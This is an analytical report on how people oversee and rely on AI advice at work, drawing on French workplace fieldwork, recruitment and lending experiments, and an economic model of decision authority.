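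The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, but the loss appears again in the update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only experiments with generative AI. For the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, 1,955 of them from 420 papers by late October 2026. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

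Only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI alone, so the negative finding comes from a small part of the evidence. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked just 30 at each stage. Their most practical result is that pairs did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance. An insurer could test this by having the tool collect the documents and estimate the repair cost while the handler alone decides what caused the leak. The evidence is a correlation across very different studies, though, so it justifies no more than including such an arm in a pilot.

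Most of the older experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and it never told participants which answers were right. Ten of the 74 gave such feedback in some conditions, and their pairs tended to do better. The contrast was clearest where the AI also explained its advice, with g at about 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The estimate with feedback is too uncertain to rule out zero, and none of the 74 studies had varied feedback within the same experiment. An insurer that seeds errors could do this at little cost because it already knows the right answers. It could show them to half of its handlers after each claim, withhold them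 from the rest, and compare how many new errors each half catches.

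## Engine inspectors and planners in French workplaces

In 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani gave the French government a report on AI policy, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*. It treated the work of people and machines as complementary, but drew a distinction that French researchers still use. Some ways of working with a machine enable people to do more and use their judgement, while others reduce them to following its instructions. Good software alone doesn't determine which of the two an organisation gets, so Villani advised distinguishing the forms and trying them out.

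The French labour ministry and Inria, the national research institute for digital technology, founded the LaborIA laboratory in November 2021 to study how AI changes work. Borel (2024), in *Etude des impacts de l'IA sur le travail*, reports on its fieldwork, most of it from the first half of 2023. LaborIA's researchers visited people whose own jobs were changing, whereas in most of the experiments on reliance, people did an unfamiliar task for about an hour.

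### Three studies and six risks

The project began with a telephone survey, described in Condé and Ferguson's *Usages et impacts de l'IA sur le travail, au prisme des décideurs* (2023). In September 2022, interviewers reached 250 managers in companies and public bodies with more than 50 staff. Only 53 had an AI system running or planned, or 42 after weighting the sample to match French organisations. Of the managers who used AI, 96 per cent thought it had had a positive effect on work, but this group was small and none of them were interviewed as staff representatives.

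In the second study, researchers followed ten AI projects over six to nine months, holding three rounds of interviews, mostly with the people in charge. In the third study, researchers watched staff use AI systems in six workplaces and interviewed them, their managers and the systems' designers. The workplaces were a metalworking firm, a large aviation company, a government department and three other public bodies.

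The researchers looked for six kinds of risk that Charly Pecoste and Yann Ferguson, LaborIA's scientific director, set out in 2022. The examples in the table come from LaborIA's own cases.

| What is at risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Human-resources staff feared that a chatbot would take over the advice colleagues used to ask them for |
| Skills and professional identity | Public employees refused ready-made replies because writing their own kept their knowledge fresh |
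| Relations with colleagues | Engine inspectors who worked in pairs expected to end up alone with the AI |
| Freedom from surveillance | Metalworkers feared that estimates of production hours would turn into time limits |
| Autonomy | A production planner felt he had to fit his schedule to the software's forecast |
| Responsibility | An IT director who could not understand an email filter left more and more of the checking to it |

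Only the last two rows are directly about who decides. The others affect whether people want to decide, which Sterz and colleagues counted among their conditions for effective oversight.

Borel calls an arrangement enabling when it increases people's abilities and skills, and alienating when they lose control of their work and awareness of its results. The idea of enabling comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges a situation by what it leaves people really able to do. Borel traces the difference to a conflict between managers, who want reliability, speed and lower costs, and staff, who want a tool that fits the work as they actually do it and leaves them their expertise. The arrangement tends to be enabling if the two sides find a compromise. He adds that the same tool is often both enabling and alienating within the same team, as it was for the engine inspectors.

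### Inspecting an engine twice

The technicians at the aviation company examine the inside of aircraft engines with a borescope, a thin probe that carries a camera. They place the probe, watch the video for damage, classify any defect they find, measure it, and check the technical documents to see whether it is within tolerance. They work in pairs because classifying a defect is partly a matter of opinion. A defect that looks trivial from one angle can be far out of tolerance when seen from another.

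The company was testing an AI system that marks possible defects in the video, finds the relevant passage in the documents and drafts the report. The technicians still classified each defect and decided whether to accept it. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues describe, the company was automating much of the information gathering and analysis but not the selection of a decision, so the technicians' authority appeared safe in principle.

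During the trial, two technicians still signed for each inspection. They also had to check with and without the AI, in effect a small parallel run, though apparently the same people did both checks. Some technicians avoided the double check, which Borel reads as a way of contesting a tool they thought ineffective. Avoiding it would also make any figures from the trial less reliable. If the most experienced technicians skip the check, the remaining inspections will exaggerate what the AI adds, because less experienced technicians miss more on their own.

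The AI also changed the order of the work. Previously, a technician who found a defect stopped, recorded it, classified it and moved on. With the AI, technicians first went all the way round a stage of the engine (a ring of blades), marking defects. They then consulted the AI's detections and returned to each defect to measure it. A team manager pointed out that some defects look exactly alike, so a technician who comes back later has to be sure it is the same defect. He thought this could create doubt and cause people to miss things.

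If the new inspections had turned out worse, the company could not have told whether the AI or the new order was the cause. It would have needed a third set of inspections, done in the new order with the AI's marks hidden. The researchers learnt of this problem by asking people how they worked, and a table of defects found and missed would not have shown it.

Technicians also complained about the number of detections. One got four pages of defects before he had finished one stage, and another spoke of 150 defects per stage, most of them unimportant. Sorting these took time, but the system might also save time on looking up documents and writing the report, which usually took between 45 and 90 minutes. Borel gives no measured total time, so it is unclear whether inspections became faster.

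The technicians wanted a say in how sensitive the system was. One wanted it to show him only where his findings differed from the AI's. That comparison would also have helped the company estimate how many defects both had missed. Suppose a technician working without seeing the AI's marks finds 40 real defects, the AI finds 45, and 36 of them are the same. Together they have found 49. If each is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other has found it, the estimated total is 40 × 45 / 36 = 50, which leaves about one that neither found. The estimate is too low if some defects are hard for both to find, which seems likely for damage in a dark corner.

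### Signing for a computer

The technicians worried most about what would happen after the trial. The AI could replace the second technician, and the first would then sign alone. One said he was afraid of having to "sign for a computer's inspection" and would change jobs rather than do it. He accepted the AI as an aid as long as he remained the inspector.

His fear makes sense even though nobody proposed to take away his formal authority over each defect. The system records what it marks. If a technician dismissed a mark and the defect later proved serious, a client or manager could point out that the AI had found it and he had ignored it. A colleague concluded that they would have to deal with every mark, however trivial. A technician in this position takes a risk only when he disagrees with the AI. The claims handler who has to write a report for every override has a milder version of the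 same problem.

The second technician also gave the inspector someone to argue with. When two inspectors disagree, each can ask what the other has seen and change his mind, but the AI marks the video without giving reasons. An inspector left alone with the AI therefore loses a check on his own reasoning as well as a second person looking for defects, and a count of defects found might not show the loss for a long time.

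Skills were another concern. To join the team, a technician has to pass a test in finding the right passage in the documents, and the AI was going to find it for them. Experienced inspectors could manage without the AI if the network failed abroad, but they doubted that a newcomer who had always been given the link could.

Some technicians, though, liked having the AI catch defects they had missed when tired, or found it reassuring when its findings matched theirs. Local history may also have contributed to the resistance. At one of the company's sites, a young team had largely run itself for three years, bypassing the planning and workshop managers, so its members had reason to see any standard procedure as a way of bringing them back under control. Borel treats the technicians' objections mainly as a defence of their craft. A simpler explanation is that the system marked too many trivial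 defects. With eight interviews at the company, it is hard to know how much each explanation matters.

The team manager asked how anyone could check that an inspector was still watching the video and had not come to rely completely on the AI. Interviews can't establish this, because people are poor judges of their own attention. The company could have tested it by seeding errors, for example by mixing in recordings of known defects with the AI's marks removed.

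### The planner's green box

The metalworking firm makes steel frames for buildings. Its production manager had always planned the work from experience, using a loose spreadsheet and aiming for broad trends. The new software estimated the hours each job would take and compared the plan with the labour available. A box on the screen turned red if there was too little labour, blue if there was too much and green if the labour matched the plan.

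The manager explained his objection with a hypothetical example. If the software estimated 106 hours for a job and he estimated 200, it would show that he had entered about 100 too many. He felt that the box had to be green even if that did not match his own estimate. The software let him enter 200, and no one had ordered him to follow it. But a red or blue box looks like a mistake, and a planner who sees enough of them may start entering whatever estimate turns the box green.

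Unlike the inspectors, he got a revised tool. The firm's head of research and development reduced the number of entries, replaced exact hours with tick boxes, and made it easier for the manager to correct a forecast. The new version was less precise but closer to the way he already planned. He began using it but kept his old spreadsheet for the time being. Borel considers this a successful compromise.

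It may be one, but the manager also said that he was starting to rely on the software's estimates, and that for plans two or three weeks ahead it would eventually replace his intuition. He described one case in which his date and the software's differed by about a week. He kept his own, and the software's turned out to be closer. It is sensible to learn from that, but it is a single case, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish a planner who is learning when to trust a forecast from one who has stopped checking it. The firm could tell which he was doing if he recorded his own estimate before seeing the software's, as in the claims test.

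### Alerts that nobody noticed

At one of the public bodies, staff who handled job advertisements used software that warned them of possible legal irregularities. Some team leaders thought some of their staff now relied on it entirely. Before the software, teams had held sessions to check advertisements together. One team leader said there had probably been more errors then, but these had made people question what they were doing.

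This account comes from the team leaders, and nobody tested it. The staff described the alerts as rare and mostly predictable, and some were so used to them that the researchers had to remind these staff that the alerts existed. One employee said that 90 per cent of her alerts were false, because the software did not recognise that her sector required a special authorisation. Borel describes the system as effective, with a high share of justified alerts, but gives no figure. The employee's estimate and Borel's description could both be true if the employee's sector was unusual.

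A senior manager took the absence of complaints as a good sign, reasoning that he would have heard if the alerts had got in the way. But people who have stopped noticing the alerts don't complain either. If they have also stopped reading the advertisements closely, the irregularities most likely to get through are the ones the software misses. These produce no alert, so an override rate would not include them. The public body could test whether staff still catch these by planting a few irregular advertisements that it knows the software won't flag.

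Borel argues from cases like this that a worker can be dominated through passivity as well as command. He takes three forms of passivity from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc: trusting the system too much, settling for a passable answer because it took no effort, and being too cautious. He says all three disengage people from the work and wear down their expertise, which makes them more dependent on the system.

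The team leaders' description of their staff fits excess confidence. An inspector would be settling for a passable answer if he read only the passage the AI had found when another document might change the verdict. Excess caution can also be passive, though this is harder to recognise because caution sounds like the opposite of passivity. An inspector who treats every trivial mark as a defect because he no longer trusts his own eye is letting the system decide. He and the overconfident employee would look alike in a log of decisions, since both nearly always go along with the system.

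"Dominated" is a strong word for this, since someone who relies on a sound tool for a dull check and uses the time for something better has arguably gained freedom. Borel's argument depends on reliance eroding the ability to do without the tool. He reports people's fears and impressions about this, but did not test whether staff who relied on the alerts had become worse at spotting irregularities. His argument is still useful to an organisation planning a trial, because it implies that a lack of conflict is weak evidence that staff remain in charge.

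### What went with the better arrangements

Borel finds the compromise he seeks at two of the six workplaces. The metalworking firm reached it by changing the tool after its planner objected. The government department acted earlier, inviting the officials who would use its software to the design workshops.

Those officials checked files for anomalies, including overpayments that the department had to recover. The new software listed the anomalies for them. In the workshops, a junior official's vote counted as much as a senior manager's. The officials insisted on a reminder to return to open cases, which the first version lacked. One said it was unmanageable without one. The project began with the aim of automating work, but the exercise showed managers how many of the steps needed a person, and staff ended up getting more credit for their work. Some participants went on to train their colleagues.

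Even there the results were mixed. One official had enjoyed hunting for errors in a spreadsheet and was bored when the software showed them all at once. A supervisor worried that the department would soon need fewer people because the number of anomalies was falling. Nobody had designed the software for supervisors, so they lost the dashboards they used to build, and they responded by tightening their control over the comments that officials wrote in the files. The project seems to have been enabling for some officials but less so for their supervisors.

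Borel also distinguishes five ways AI can add to people's work. It can do what they do poorly, relieve them of low-value tasks, achieve something with them that neither could alone, even out differences between colleagues, or make their work more secure by checking it. He recommends starting with checking, where the person does the job and the AI reviews it, much like the second reader of an X-ray. People then form their own view before they see the AI's, which in the experiments made them somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. The benefit depends on how many false alarms the AI raises, and 150 alerts per stage would make the check less reassuring.

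His other recommendations are mostly about who takes part and when. Organisations should start from what staff actually do, which often differs from their job descriptions, and involve them from the beginning. Designers, managers, users and staff representatives (whom the employer may be legally required to consult) should agree on what the AI is for, who maintains and supervises it, and how many errors are acceptable. They should keep meeting after the launch, because the system and the work both change. Explanations should help a particular person with a particular task. The organisation should also expect surprises, tolerate some mistakes and let staff argue about what counts as good work.

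Borel's recommendation on acceptable errors comes closest to a test, but he does not suggest how to count such errors. An employer could follow all of his advice, end up with a tool that everyone likes, and still not know how many wrong outputs its staff let through.

### What eight interviews can establish

A count of errors would have missed much of what LaborIA found. Interviews revealed the changed order of inspection, the reasons for avoiding the double check, and the pressure to turn a box green. They also showed that staff had to correct the systems, update them when regulations changed and sort out false alarms. The project plans had left out this work, and staff usually had no time set aside for it. In the human-resources case, Borel gave this lack of recognition as the main reason so few people volunteered to improve the chatbot.

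The evidence for anything beyond that is thin. At the aviation company, the researchers observed for two half-days and interviewed eight people, five of them technicians. Across all six workplaces, they observed for about ten days and did 66 interviews. Borel's report mentions more than 1,000 hours of interviews for the whole project, but its tables imply roughly 100 interviews, which would mean around ten hours each, so the figure probably includes other work.

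No workplace had a control group, and no one counted missed defects or unlawful advertisements before and after. According to the report's appendix on method, material of this kind is badly suited to causal explanation or generalisation. That caution should also apply to the report's main claim. Borel notes that fear of replacement often appeared where staff had no part in the design. But the engine inspectors also had a highly skilled craft, an unusually independent team and a system that produced many false alarms, any of which could explain the conflict. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since Borel identifies a successful compromise partly by whether people came to accept the tool.

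The systems are also old. Most detected defects, predicted hours or applied fixed rules, and the telephone survey predates ChatGPT. Only one of the ten projects in the second study, at an online publisher, involved a generative model. Insee, the French statistics office, reports that AI use tripled between 2023 and 2025 in companies with fewer than 250 employees. The inspectors' 150 marks per stage may therefore be of little use for judging a current system. The worry about signing alone depends much less on the technology. It could grow if the AI gets better, because a second inspector would be harder to justify.

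LaborIA and Ferguson have since helped design Café IA's *Module IA Travail* (2025), teaching material for employees, managers and unions that want to discuss AI at work. LaborIA also holds exchanges with similar laboratories as part of an international network that Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, presents as a bottom-up way of shaping AI policy and practice.

French public bodies still seem to fall short of the early involvement that Borel recommends. *Enquête agents sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (modernisation.gouv.fr, 2026) surveyed 1,867 public employees who already had contact with AI tools. Only 38 per cent said they had been involved in the rollout, and 31 per cent said their employer had trained them. The survey was conducted online and almost a quarter of the answers came from the education ministry, so the percentages may not hold for the public service as a whole. Three government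 inspectorates (IGF, IGAS et IGA, 2026) also found that digital departments still run most AI projects in the administration, without consistent backing from the top managers who could ensure that projects take account of work processes, skills and risks.

In the same survey, 55 per cent said they used AI tools outside the official framework. An office that tests only the tool it has bought would not learn how those employees share decisions with the other tools they use.

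## Recruiters and lenders given accurate, poor and biased advice

LaborIA's researchers could not change the AI systems they studied, for example by making the inspection software better or worse to see how the technicians reacted. They also rarely knew when the software was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can set how often the AI is right and whom it favours, and use cases with known answers. Experiments are much less realistic, though, because the participants have no manager, colleagues or applicants waiting for a reply.

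### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment on whether recruiters try less hard when their AI is better. The algorithms it used are simple by current standards, but people still cite the result as a warning. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard revisited the experiment in 2026 as part of its foundational research.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, most of them in the United States, for an hour at their usual rate (about $40 on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's actual mathematical ability. The recruiters saw only parts of each CV.

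One group had no AI. The other three got a recommendation on every application from an AI and were told, correctly, that it was right in more than 99 per cent, about 85 per cent or about 75 per cent of cases. The most accurate, the "perfect" AI, reported the right answer. The 85 per cent AI was the best of those built by about 400 software engineers in an earlier experiment, and the 75 per cent AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and learnt after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and its figures adjust for the recruiters' backgrounds.

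| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The difference in time is the firmest result. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other groups. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI took about as long as those with none, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI slowed people down than that the better AI made them lazy, which is the usual interpretation. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open noticeably more sections of the CV, so they probably spent the extra time wondering whether to believe the recommendation.

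It is much less certain that the weaker AI also led to better decisions. A gap at least as large as the one between 75.4 and 74.4 per cent would turn up about half the time even if the two AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua also asked recruiters how confident they were and scored each decision from 1 to 10, with the most points for being right and sure of it. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. He had registered both measures in advance. Dell'Acqua writes in his abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they learnt to work with it, but their lead over the group without AI was about the same in the first sixteen scored applications as in the last sixteen.

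Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same table, arguing that the recruiters given the 85 per cent AI relied on it too little. On its own, the AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time, almost 11 percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it.

The figures in the table allow a rough reconstruction of how this happened. Of every 1,000 recommendations from that AI, 850 are right and 150 wrong. The recruiters followed 739 of them and decided 744 cases correctly, so they must have rejected about 78 of the wrong recommendations and 184 of the right ones. They caught about half of the errors, a better share than the 30 per cent in the claims example, but lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations.

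The same calculation gives a strange result for the AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. If recruiters ignored it, were right 72 per cent of the time and made mistakes unrelated to its mistakes, they would still agree with it on about 61 per cent of applications. The recruiters who were given its advice followed it on only 53 per cent. Combined with their accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 95 per cent of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who got more than a quarter of applications wrong on their own. The measure of following may count something other than plain agreement, but either way an employer shouldn't rely on the 53 per cent figure.

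Collins also noticed that the instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the number. They described one AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75 and 85 per cent, and that some of these words produced the effect. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time. If he is right about the words, a company could keep its better AI and describe it more modestly.

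### Why a company might prefer a less reliable AI

The theory behind the experiment is easier to defend than the accuracy result. In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI leads to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter values a right decision at 1. A thorough check always gives the right answer, but the effort takes away 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8 to her. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and gets 15 per cent of the applications wrong.

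In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate, in which real authority goes to whoever has the information. In their version, a company chooses whether an employee or an AI makes the final decision, knowing that the choice will affect how hard the employee works.

Suppose a company wants to fill a post. Its favourite candidate is worth 100 to the company but only 50 to its recruiter, who prefers someone else. The recruiter's favourite is worth 100 to her and 90 to the company. If nobody can tell the candidates apart, the post stays empty and is worth nothing to either.

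The recruiter works out who is who with probability *e*, which depends on her effort and costs her 50*e*². The AI does so with probability *E*, at no cost, and recommends the company's favourite. If the recruiter has the final decision, she picks her own favourite when she knows the candidates. When she doesn't, she accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one. Her expected gain is therefore:

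100*e* + 50*E*(1 − *e*) − 50*e*²

The first term is what she gets from her own work, the second is what she gets from the AI when her own work fails, and the third is her effort. The gain is largest when *e* = 1 − *E*/2. Without an AI, she makes the full effort because the post stays empty if she fails. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she loses less by slacking, so *e* falls to 0.75.

If the AI has the final decision, her own findings matter only when the AI finds nothing. Her best choice is therefore *e* = 1 − *E*, which is lower still. The table shows what the company gets in each case.

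| AI's chance of success (*E*) | Recruiter decides: her chance (*e*) | Value to the company | AI decides: her chance (*e*) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 75% | 80 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 86 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 90% | 55% | 90 | 10% | 90.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 95 | 0% | 100 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the company 10 points worse off if the recruiter decides, even though the AI is free and never recommends anyone bad. The recruiter's own chance of success drops by 25 percentage points, and the AI offsets only half of that drop. The AI has to succeed 90 per cent of the time before the company is as well off as it was without the AI. At that point the company may as well let the AI decide. Below 90 per cent, the recruiter should keep the decision, partly because being in charge of it makes her work harder.

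In this example, the "less reliable AI" that the company prefers to the 80 per cent one is no AI at all. The company would never choose a middling AI, because going from 80 to 50 per cent only makes things worse. Athey and colleagues find that a better AI always helps if the employee's effort responds little enough to it, or if her interests are far enough from the company's. They also find that bias can be useful. If the 50 per cent AI recommended people who were worth 90 to the company and nothing to the recruiter, she would go back to doing all the work herself, and the company would get 90 instead of 80. They call an AI with this kind of bias "antagonistic".

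Buying a worse tool on this evidence would be a mistake. In the basic model, the AI either finds the right candidate or makes no recommendation, so the recruiter never has to detect a wrong one. The model also assumes that a recruiter who tries hard enough succeeds, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters, working alone, did worse than either of the imperfect AIs. Keeping recruiters attentive helps only if their attention improves the decisions. A deliberately weak tool would also misjudge real applicants, and there are less wasteful ways to motivate staff. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people whose jobs AI partly does. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks.

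### Fair and discriminatory advice in Italy and Germany

The antagonistic AI works only if people resist advice that goes against what they want. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested something close to this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the design, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the fuller results.

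The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and each chose how much to return. On average they got 61 sums right and paid back 108 units.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on these results. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

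That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

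Neither the fair AI nor the discriminatory one had much influence on individual decisions. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, therefore wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Both statements are true, but someone who reads only the later one may think the professionals usually did what the AI recommended.

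Human-resources staff chose worse applicants because they ignored the AI's advice. Staff without AI chose applicants who averaged 59 sums, no better than picking at random, and staff with AI did about as well. If they had followed the generic AI, their choices would have averaged 65, and with the fair AI, 61. The AI's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 people it later graded.

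The discriminatory AI had little influence on single decisions, but it still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals as a whole tended to favour women and Germans, although those in banking showed no clear preference for either. With the discriminatory AI, Italians were less likely to get the job or the loan. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their conference paper that this AI turned the bias against men into one against women, but the detailed results in their longer report show that it mainly reduced the bias against men and reversed it among male professionals. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not change German professionals' preference for Germans.

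The override rate would not have revealed this to a manager. Staff rejected nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow advice because it comes from a machine). The staff were largely thinking for themselves, but the AI pushed them slightly in the same direction on every pair, and the effect added up across hundreds of people. The discriminatory outcome therefore didn't depend on anyone trusting the AI too much. The professionals' own preferences also mattered as much with an AI as without one, so both human and machine bias affected the decisions.

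The results don't support the idea that bias in an AI makes people more vigilant, but they don't rule it out. Many of the professionals may not have minded the bias. When asked beforehand what they looked for, 51 per cent preferred men, 60 per cent preferred Germans, and only 17 per cent called gender irrelevant.

### What the professionals said afterwards

On a questionnaire, the professionals rated fairness and efficiency about equally important, and being correct more important than being fast. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its advice. The researchers had told participants whether their AI was fair or discriminatory, but people with the discriminatory AI did not rate it as less fair than people with the fair AI rated theirs.

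Thirteen professionals also gave hour-long interviews, and seven of them, all Italian, joined one of two online workshops. The professionals distinguished their own prejudices from those of their employer and of society. When these conflicted, they mostly put the company's interests first and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They believed they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities, and they doubted that it could rate an interview at all. This confidence is hard to reconcile with choices that were no better than random, but the experiment gave them only six facts about each applicant, and they might have had more to contribute in a real interview.

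They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it. These complaints are reasonable, because without feedback or guidance people can only overrule the AI according to their own preferences, which is roughly what the professionals did.

The researchers then spent a day in Brussels with specialists in fair AI, design and ethics, and held another workshop with eight policymakers from the Commission. Both groups wanted organisations to examine the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, not just whether staff had followed the rules. Other proposals were to show staff data on their own performance and biases, and to have the person and the AI question each other. The report also says staff should be able to justify overrides, though requiring this could discourage them from objecting, as with the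 claims handler.

### When the bias grows

The Joint Research Centre compared one discriminatory AI with one fair one, so its results can't show whether people would start to object if the bias were more blatant. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of résumé screening, Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington varied the degree of bias. They conclude that biased recommendations from a language model alter people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy.

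Their study also looked at the effect of taking an implicit-association test before the screening. The test times how quickly people sort words or pictures when, for example, one ethnic group shares a key with high-status jobs and then with low-status ones. A difference in speed is supposed to reveal an association they might not admit to. Whether or not it does, taking the test draws people's attention to their own prejudices just before they judge others, and an employer could use it in a trial for that reason alone.

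### How far this applies to an office

Little money was at stake in the first two experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 extra, and the professionals in Italy and Germany made around five euros on average. No one lost a job because of their decisions. People might read a CV for longer than 20 seconds if they had to work with the person afterwards. But a recruiter with 300 applications for one post may well spend less time than that, so the experiments don't necessarily understate how long real recruiters spend on each CV.

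The difference in feedback is more important. Dell'Acqua told recruiters twelve times whether they had been right, while Gaudeul and colleagues gave no such feedback. A real recruiter learns after some months how her hires are doing, but almost nothing about the people she turned down. A bank likewise learns little about the customers it refused. If the tool wrongly rejects good applicants, staff who follow it will rarely see evidence of the mistake. Offices are closer to the European experiment in this respect, and arguably worse.

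Both experiments were also too short to show whether reliance grows with use. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster in the second half of the task without becoming less accurate, which could mean they were improving with practice or starting to get careless.

A manager could make staff more careful, or could make them less so by judging them on how quickly they fill posts and how well the new employees perform. In the European experiment, the discriminatory AI also picked the better performers. If staff put the company's interests first, as those interviewed said they did, a manager who rewards only performance gives them a reason to follow that AI more often.

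At least one much larger experiment has involved recruiters in a real firm, though it divided the work between humans and AI differently. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision using the interview and a standardised test. Interviews by the AI led to 12 per cent more job offers, which professional recruiters had not predicted. The AI gathered information but made no recommendations, so the experiment did not test how recruiters treat a bad recommendation. It does show that a firm can run a large randomised experiment with real applicants.

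### What to try before buying a screening tool

An employer can copy most of these designs using applications it has already decided on. The hardest part is finding out which applicants were good. Dell'Acqua solved this by choosing a single skill he had test scores for. An employer could do the same with applicants who all took a work test, including those it rejected, and hide the scores from the staff in the trial. Performance reviews are a poorer substitute because they exist only for the people who got the job.

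The employer could then randomly assign staff to work without the tool, with the tool as the supplier delivers it, or with a version the employer has deliberately made worse. It should also score the tool alone on the same applications, because that comparison showed Dell'Acqua's recruiters losing 11 points. The descriptions of the tool given to staff should differ only in the accuracy figure. If the employer suspects that the wording matters, it can test that separately by giving two groups the same tool, described confidently to one and cautiously to the other.

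To test for bias as well, the employer can take pairs of equally qualified applicants and vary the names so that each profile appears equally often as a man and as a woman. The tool then favours men for some groups of staff and neither sex for others. Staff should choose men about half the time. Any difference between the groups comes from the advice, whatever prejudices staff already had. Strengthening the tool's preference in steps would show when, if ever, staff begin to resist it. Half of the staff could take an implicit-association test first. The test has to use only closed or invented applications, because the employer can't let a deliberately biased tool affect a real applicant.

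Detecting a small bias takes a large trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of men chosen, the employer needs about 1,560 decisions in each group, and more if each person makes a dozen of them. For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, about 90 per group are enough. A firm with 15 recruiters can therefore find out whether they go along with crude discrimination, but it will have to look for subtler discrimination in the tool's output, by running thousands of altered applications through it without staff.

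The trial should also record how long people spend on each application and which parts they open. In the European experiment, people's answers about whether they relied on the tool had no detectable connection with what they did. Interviews are more useful for finding out what staff think their employer wants from them. If they think it wants speed, the employer should probably deal with that before choosing a tool.

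## Consultants who chose their own way of using AI

In the hiring experiments, recruiters who had an AI got its recommendation on every application, but staff who keep a chatbot open in a browser tab choose what to ask it and what to do with the answer. In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, let researchers study several hundred of its consultants working this way with OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

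### A task GPT-4 could do and one built to mislead it

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. The 758 participants were mostly early in their careers. Each first did a task without AI, so the researchers knew roughly how good each person was. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. BCG told supervisors who the top 20 per cent were, and the bottom 5 per cent lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

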